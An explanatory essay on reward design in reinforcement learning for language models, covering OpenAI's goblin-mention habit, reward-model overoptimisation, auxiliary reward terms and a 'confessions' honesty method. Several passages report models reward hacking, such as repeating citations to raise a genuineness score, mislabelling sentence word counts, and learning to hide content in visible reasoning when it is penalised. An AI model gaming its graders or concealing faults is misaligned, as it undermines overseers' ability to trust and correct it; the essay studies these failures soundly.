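The Nerdy personality's instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world could have encouraged some mentions of goblins by themselves. But the mentions were also becoming more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give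 higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, invite both goblins and playful language. The comparison still doesn't prove that the reward responded to the words themselves, because outputs with a goblin may have been more playful throughout, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. Either way, a method such as GRPO rewards the whole rollout, so training reinforces the goblin along with the playfulness around it. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, and OpenAI didn't publish how much higher the scores were.

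Even a slight preference in a grader may be enough. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on the scores of a language-model judge whose prompt gave it an irrelevant preference, and the preference passed to the trained model. They then scored every output with two judges that had different preferences and split the reward into two parts:

$$r = c + \alpha s$$

Here $c$ is the average of the two scores and $s$ is half their difference. When $\alpha$ is 1, the reward equals the original judge's score. The difference accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but setting $\alpha$ to 0 stopped the preference from passing to the model in both settings tested. The model still learned the required format from the shared part. In one setting, however, the effect appeared with one wording of the judge's preference but not with two others.

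### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit spread to responses without them, the company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions had gone from 10 to 50 mentions per thousand responses, the rate without them might have gone from 0.2 to 1. The second increase is much smaller in absolute terms, but it affects far more conversations.

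A reward applied in one condition can affect a model's outputs in others because the same parameters produce them all. An update that makes mentions of goblins more likely in one kind of response can make them more likely in other kinds, much as the probabilities of similar outputs rose together in Shang and colleagues' mathematical model.

It can also be useful when a reward term's effect spreads beyond the responses it targets. Liu and colleagues' conditioned length term rewarded brevity only in correct answers, yet wrong answers got shorter too. Before training, only 14.4% of the model's AIME responses were within the length limit, so at most 14.4% were both wrong and within it. After training with GDPO, 42.3% of responses were wrong and only 12.3% were too long, so at least 30% were both wrong and within the limit. This spread is easy to explain, since a model often can't tell in advance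 which of its answers will be right. In the Nerdy case, by contrast, the model could see the instructions, and the habit still spread.

### Why the goblins stayed

Removing a reward term stops it from influencing later updates, but it doesn't reverse earlier ones. A habit can also survive in training data, because developers often use a model's own outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a verbal tic more common, the tic appears in outputs that developers reuse as examples, and the next round of training makes the model still more likely to produce it.

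A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. The habit of mentioning creatures also extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in the version of GPT-5.4 that it tracked. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about these creatures, or any others, unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's query (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). An instruction like this can suppress the words without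 changing the model's tendency to produce them.

The evidence that recycled outputs sustained the habit is incomplete. The creature words were in the fine-tuning data, but OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without them. The Nerdy reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, since that model began training before the discovery. Either cause would explain why the habit outlasted the personality.

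### Training past the peak

The harm from a flawed reward also depends on how long the model trains on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they trained language models on a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

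They found that the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how useful the proxy is early on, and $\beta$ how quickly it stops being useful. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is back to zero when $d$ is $e$, or about 2.7, times as large. The table uses invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$.

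| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, since at any given divergence the score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

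*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

The amount of preference data limits how far a developer can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

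$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and $p$ is the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and more data raises it only slowly. With $p$ at 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by 37%.

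In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the best gold score rose with the amount of data roughly as the formula predicts, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. For this test, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool without training any policies, and they again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

Another response to overoptimisation is to collect new preferences on the trained model's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with small models. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds but never quite disappeared, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Keeping the preference data from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Starting each round from the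 original model was more reliable than carrying over the policy from earlier rounds, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation even with a better reward model. This failure to recover is a more controlled demonstration of the goblin problem, in which correcting the reward left the earlier learning in place.

A flawed proxy doesn't always produce a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

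Sometimes performance falls almost from the start of training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports such a decline in a 476-step GRPO run on legal questions, based on tests of three early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions.

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, the model was 43 percentage points less accurate after training than before. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. KL divergence was still tiny at step 45, so a KL limit would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the early decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had warned that a small, well-targeted change to a model could cause this kind of decline.

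DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph of one such run, in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The developers had already made the preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's training data similar in length, so controlling for this well-known correlate of preference wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking. They don't explain why they chose 400 steps, and the right number would probably differ for another reward model.

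### When added terms help

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Developers could also use Han and colleagues' Love model without training on it, to help screen new chatbot versions before release. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that hadn't been optimised for Love reactions, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave those reactions. For training, the researchers thought a reward weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. They also suggested rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high, which might remove the incentive for pointless goodbyes, but they didn't test this.

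An added term may even have reduced sycophancy, which user feedback had made worse. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are different models, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

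Penalties apply only to what the grader can detect. Researchers have found, for example, that penalising undesirable content in a model's visible reasoning can teach the model to hide that content.

Public accounts also give a skewed picture of added terms, because companies have most reason to explain failures that people have noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the publication of OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update was more notable than its contents. The model's flattery was already a big news story by then, and the goblins were also easy to notice and count. A reward that made a model slightly too confident would be much harder to spot, and a term that worked would rarely prompt a public investigation.

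## How should one decide whether to add, change or remove a term?

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins by counting words after users had complained. A developer can catch many such problems before release by testing each reward term separately. The steps below draw on the theory of optimal rewards and on failures in real training runs.

1. Write down what the term is for: helping the model learn, correcting a flaw in the main reward, or expressing a second goal. The purpose determines what counts as success.
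2. Check that this model has the limit or flaw in question. A term that compensates for a missing weakness can only get in the way.
3. Choose the form by working out which bad outputs would score well under it. This takes an afternoon, and a failed training run takes much longer.
4. Train with and without the term and change nothing else. Otherwise the term gets the credit for gains that any training would have produced.
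5. Try several weights, because a single run can't distinguish a bad term from a badly weighted one.
6. Compare the runs on a measure that no term in the reward uses. Training raises the reward whether or not the model improves.
7. Read outputs from each run. Measures detect only the faults that someone thought of.
8. Repeat the test when the base model changes, since the weakness may have gone.

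### Before training

Game-playing agents show what can happen without the second step. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, trained agents on 61 Atari games with and without a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The chance that an agent with a fixed bonus beat one trained on the game score alone was 0.49. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, but hurt performance in James Bond.

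For a language model, the corresponding check is to measure how often its outputs are correct before training. Suppose the maths model attempts each of several hundred problems 16 times, and fails all 16 attempts on only 5% of the problems. Credit for partial progress could supply a missing signal only on that 5%, so the developer has little reason to add it.

Suppose a developer wants shorter responses because every token costs money, and only 26% of responses fit within 4,000 tokens. The developer finds that, on most problems the model can solve, at least one correct attempt is short, so training has short correct answers to reinforce. If there were none, rewarding brevity only in correct answers would have no effect at first.

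The choice of form comes down to whether wrong answers can earn the length reward. When correctness is a matter of degree, the developer can also let the auxiliary reward grow with it. Verma describes a search agent whose main reward is F1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer. The agent's other rewards cover cost, redundancy and support from sources. Verma multiplies their sum by

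$$F_1 \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-F_1}}$$

This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It suits bonuses better than penalties, because it reduces penalties most for the worst answers. If the penalties added up to more than 1.37, a perfect answer would score below a completely wrong one.

### Three runs compared

The developer now trains the maths model three times, with the same starting point, data, number of steps and normalisation method. The first run rewards only correctness. The second adds 0.5 for any response within the limit, and the third adds 0.5 only if the response is both within the limit and correct.

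Afterwards, each model solves 1,000 new problems. Mathematicians read 200 solutions from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and judge whether the reasoning is sound. None of the rewards uses their verdict. All the figures are invented.

| | Accuracy | Within limit | Correct and within limit | Average tokens | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 26% | 24% | 6,900 | 56% |
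| Correctness only | 70% | 30% | 28% | 6,200 | 61% |
| Length added | 62% | 94% | 60% | 2,100 | 48% |
| Length paid only if correct | 70% | 74% | 58% | 3,300 | 62% |

From these figures, the developer can calculate the average total reward of every model under both ways of paying for length.

| | Total if any short answer earns 0.5 | Total if only correct short answers do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.77 | 0.76 |
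| Correctness only | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Length added | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Length paid only if correct | 1.07 | 0.99 |

A developer who watched only the total reward of the run with the added length term would see it climb from 0.77 to 1.09. The length term added 0.34, while correctness fell by 0.02, and the model ended up worse at mathematics than before training. Comparing the three runs by total reward wouldn't reveal the problem either, because this run has the highest total.

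The mathematicians' verdict can be used to decide which model is better, but reward totals can't, because each model trained with a length term scores highest on the reward it was trained on. The verdict also shows more damage from the added length term than accuracy does. Only 77% of that run's correct answers had sound reasoning, compared with 87% for the run rewarded only for correctness.

The developer should choose the run that applies the length term only to correct answers. It matches the correctness-only run in accuracy and soundness while using just over half as many tokens. If the length term had been meant to raise accuracy, the same results would be a reason to drop it.

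The size of the test matters too. With 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 62% is about 2 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. With the 30 problems of a single AIME set, it would be about 12 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. Training runs also vary, so the developer should repeat each one with different random seeds.

### Weights, samples and new models

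The best weight for an auxiliary term is hard to guess. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a curiosity bonus to the training of agents that work from images. Weights between 0.1 and 0.3 did best. At 0.5 the bonus distracted the agent, and a very low weight gave it too little incentive to explore. Chen and colleagues found no single weight that worked well across games. In James Bond, a strong bonus did better than a moderate one, even though researchers consider the game easy to explore.

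For the maths model, the developer might try weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and prefer one where nearby weights give similar results. If accuracy is fine at 0.5 but collapses at 0.6, a small change in the training data could make it collapse too.

Someone should also read the outputs, as a real case shows. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal cases. One auxiliary term was the share of the model's citations that matched real statutes. With ordinary GRPO, that share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score for applying the right law hardly changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

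The model had learned to repeat citations. Its citations per response rose from 3.18 to 12.46, and it mentioned each correct and relevant statute 4.87 times on average, up from 1.21. If two of four citations are genuine, the genuine share is 0.5. Repeating a genuine one eight more times raises the share to 10 out of 12, or 0.83, without removing either false citation. A reader would notice the repetition within a few responses, and the developer could then count repetitions in every later run. Counting each statute once would remove this way of raising the score.

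When the base model changes, the developer has to go back to the second step. Suppose a new model already keeps 95% of its answers within the limit. The length term then rarely has any effect, but it can still do harm. As with a rare format error, GRPO would heavily penalize the occasional long answer, even if it contained the clearest proof. If a run without the term does as well, the developer should leave it out.

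### Phasing terms in and out

Some terms are useful for only part of training, and whether to phase them in or out depends on their purpose. A term that helps the model learn can be removed once the model no longer needs it. A term that represents a second goal usually has to be in the reward at the end of training. A term that corrects a flawed reward has to stay for as long as that reward is used, because the flaw will affect training again if the correction is removed.

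The simplest way to remove a term is to shrink its weight on a fixed schedule. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) adds a bonus for correct solutions that resemble expert-guided ones and multiplies it by $1 - t/T$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total, so the bonus's weight falls linearly to zero over training.

It is hard to know in advance how long a model needs an auxiliary term. *CDE* (2025) compared schedules for an exploration bonus based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. All three schedules that reduced the bonus beat keeping it constant. But in *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), which trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, a linear decline did worst of the schedules tested. It lowered exact matches with the reference answers by an average of 2.35 percentage points, probably because the auxiliary rewards faded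 too early.

Some terms need no schedule because they shrink as the model learns. The entropy term in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gets smaller as the model becomes more confident. That works if the confidence is justified, but a confidently wrong model would lose its incentive to explore while it still needed to.

Length terms usually follow the opposite schedule. According to *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), a constant penalty makes a model cut its reasoning short before accuracy has stopped improving. The paper's method starts with a small reward for length, then adds a growing penalty once validation accuracy levels off. *AALC* (2025) ties the strength of its length term to validation accuracy, so the term takes effect as the model approaches a target accuracy.

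*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) phases in a length term for a model that condenses an image into a list of facts and answers from the list. A correct answer gets a reward of $1/(1+\lambda x)$, where $x$ is the list's length divided by the average length. The penalty strength $\lambda$ rises steadily from zero, so the model can learn to write a usable list before it has to write a short one. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, a correct answer from a list of average length gets 0.67, and one from a list half as long gets 0.8.

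Increasing the term's weight on a schedule wouldn't necessarily have fixed the maths run that rewarded any short answer. Once the term reaches full strength, short and less accurate answers again get more reward on average, so with enough training the model would probably shift towards them.

### Letting results set the strength

Chen and colleagues developed a method that adjusts the strength of an exploration bonus during training. It starts from the requirement that adding the bonus must not cost any task reward. Nobody knows the highest achievable task reward, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The policy with the bonus is trained on

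$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,(J_{\text{bonus}} - J_{\text{task}})$$

Here $J_{\text{bonus}}$ and $J_{\text{task}}$ estimate the task reward earned by the policies with and without the bonus, and $\beta$ sets how fast $\alpha$ adjusts. If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, $\alpha$ rises and the task reward counts for more. If it earns more, $\alpha$ falls, giving exploration more weight. To save computation, the two policies share part of their network and learn from each other's attempts.

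The method had a 0.65 chance of beating an agent trained only on the game score, compared with 0.49 for a fixed bonus. It also had a 0.59 chance of beating a bonus that faded on a linear schedule. In most games, exploration became less important over time, but in Carnival it became more important late in training, just as the score jumped. A schedule that only reduces the bonus could not have produced this increase. The gains were less consistent when the method used another type of bonus, and it can't make a poor bonus informative.

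Several recent methods for language models use the same mathematics to control length. *LACONIC* (2026) and *Leash* (2025) maximise the task reward while holding the average response to a token budget. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead shortens responses as long as performance stays above a threshold. When accuracy and brevity conflict, a token budget makes the model give up accuracy, while a performance threshold lets it write longer responses. The developer of the maths model wants to keep its accuracy, so the threshold is the better fit.

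*When Rewards Disagree* (2026) describes one such rule, which it uses as a baseline for video reasoning. After each step, the length weight changes by 0.01 times the relative gap between average length and the target. If responses average twice the target, the weight takes 100 steps to rise from 1 to 2. The rule uses length instead of the length reward because the reward is at its maximum for every response below the target, so it doesn't reflect how far below the target responses are. A cap of 5 keeps the weight from growing indefinitely when the model can't reach the target.

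Hu and colleagues use scores on a separate development set to decide when to drop a term. They add six auxiliary terms one at a time, including terms for format, style and genuine citations, and drop each one when the best development score has improved by less than a small threshold over four evaluations. They then return to the best saved version of the model and start training with the next term. The table gives average scores on their main legal benchmark.

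| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.7667 |
| Main reward only | 0.7684 |
| Main reward and all six terms throughout | 0.7671 |
| One term at a time, dropped when progress stops | 0.7718 |
| The same, returning to the best saved version | 0.7786 |

Keeping all six auxiliary terms throughout did slightly worse than using the main reward alone. The full method did best, but it scored only about 0.01 higher than the main reward alone. In a separate test without the initial fine-tuning, reordering the terms changed the score by up to 0.0064. Part of the full method's gain may also come from returning to the best saved version, which could help a run with no auxiliary terms too.

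The method limited the repeated citations. The model cited 4.27 statutes per response instead of 12.46, and its score for applying the right law rose to 0.681.

### Searching for a reward automatically

Automated methods can also search for the reward itself. An inner loop trains a model on a candidate reward, and an outer loop changes the reward based on how well the trained model performs. This is the optimal reward problem, with a program instead of a person designing the reward.

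*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) introduces BARFI, a method developed for small control tasks. Its inner loop trains an agent on a blend of the main reward, the designer's auxiliary reward and a learned correction. The outer loop calculates how a small change in the blend would alter the trained agent's main reward, then adjusts the blend to increase that reward. It also favours blends that still work when the agent gives little weight to distant rewards, because such blends provide useful feedback sooner.

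BARFI was tested on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and a perfect score is 500. The agent received an auxiliary reward for copying either a good strategy or a bad one.

| Method | Reward for copying a good strategy | Reward for copying a bad strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.04 |
| Adapted potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 |

The plain sum did slightly better when the advice was good and failed completely when it was bad. BARFI did well in both cases, because the outer loop could reduce the influence of bad advice. The shaping results look reversed because the auxiliary reward depended on actions, which the original theorem doesn't cover. With discounting, an agent that kept choosing the recommended action received a small penalty at every step.

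*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) applies the idea to language models. One model writes reward functions, other models train on them, and their validation performance becomes the first model's reward. Average performance rose over successive rounds on simulated household tasks and on two sets of maths problems. In mathematics, the search came to rely mainly on the reward for a correct outcome. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also selects rewards by a validation score, to find ones that help an agent in environments it didn't train on.

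But any flaw in the measure that the outer loop optimises will affect its choices. In the invented comparison of three maths runs, an outer loop that maximised the plain total would select the run with the worst reasoning. One that maximised accuracy would rank the two runs that reached 70% equally, even though one was shorter.

An outer loop that tunes reward terms to maximise a judge's score can remove a correction that works. The judge that favoured long answers gave the padded one its highest score, so the loop would set the length penalty to zero and bring the padding back.

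Testing on new problems doesn't correct for a flawed measure if the same judge scores them. In the language-model experiments, validation and test performance rose together, which is good evidence that the search hadn't merely adapted to the validation problems, but both scores could still rise if the measure itself were flawed.

When a developer searches over many candidate rewards, the best score is also partly luck. Suppose 20 candidates all produce models with a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each model on a different set of 1,000 problems. The highest score will be about 72.7% on average by chance alone. The developer should retest the winner on problems not used in the search.

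### Keeping a measure out of the reward

The model can't learn from a measure that isn't part of the reward. In the maths example, the mathematicians could identify unsound reasoning, but their verdict didn't discourage the model from producing it. Adding a score for soundness might improve the reasoning, but it would also reward whatever the grader accepts as sound, so a rise in the score would be weaker evidence of improvement.

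Cost often determines which measure a developer trains on and which they keep for testing. Human experts can't mark millions of rollouts, so the developer might train on a language model's judgement of whether a proof is sound and keep the experts for testing. This works best when the test is a different kind of check from the reward. An expert who reads the proof, or a program that checks it formally, is more likely than a second language model to catch errors the first one misses.

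A held-out measure can still influence training indirectly. A developer who uses it to choose a term's weight or decide when to stop training is selecting for a high score, though far more weakly than an optimiser that updates the model on millions of scores. After enough of these choices, the developer needs a new held-out measure.

If only one measure can detect a serious fault, I would generally keep it for testing at first.

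If the developer's only check for a fault becomes part of the reward, the developer can no longer tell whether the model has learned to hide that fault. The case for penalising a fault is much stronger when it is common, harmful and easy to grade reliably.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

Another option is to reward the model for reporting its own faults, without letting the report affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a report, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness.

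Adding an honesty reward to the task reward could fail. Suppose a shortcut that fools the grader earns 1, but admitting the shortcut reduces that to 0 and earns 0.5 for honesty. The model then gets 1 for staying silent and only 0.5 for admitting it. If the answer and the model's report about it are rewarded separately, the answer still earns 1, and the report earns its full reward only if it admits the shortcut.

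In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then wrote in the report that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average chance that the model broke an instruction and didn't report it was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to report 22% of its violations. OpenAI says nearly all the missed reports came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't recognised.

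OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, exploitable judge to score both its answers and its reports. The answers' scores rose under the weak judge but fell under a stronger one. The reports still became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept. That may not hold for every judge or for more capable models.

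The method makes bad behaviour easier to see but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI calls it a proof of concept, tested with relatively little data and computation. Rewarding the answer and the report separately doesn't fully separate what the model learns from each, because the same parameters produce both.

Such reports could help the maths model's developer estimate how many correct answers were guesses. If the developer then deducted points from answers whose reports admitted guessing, the model would again lose reward for honesty, and the reports would become less reliable as a test.
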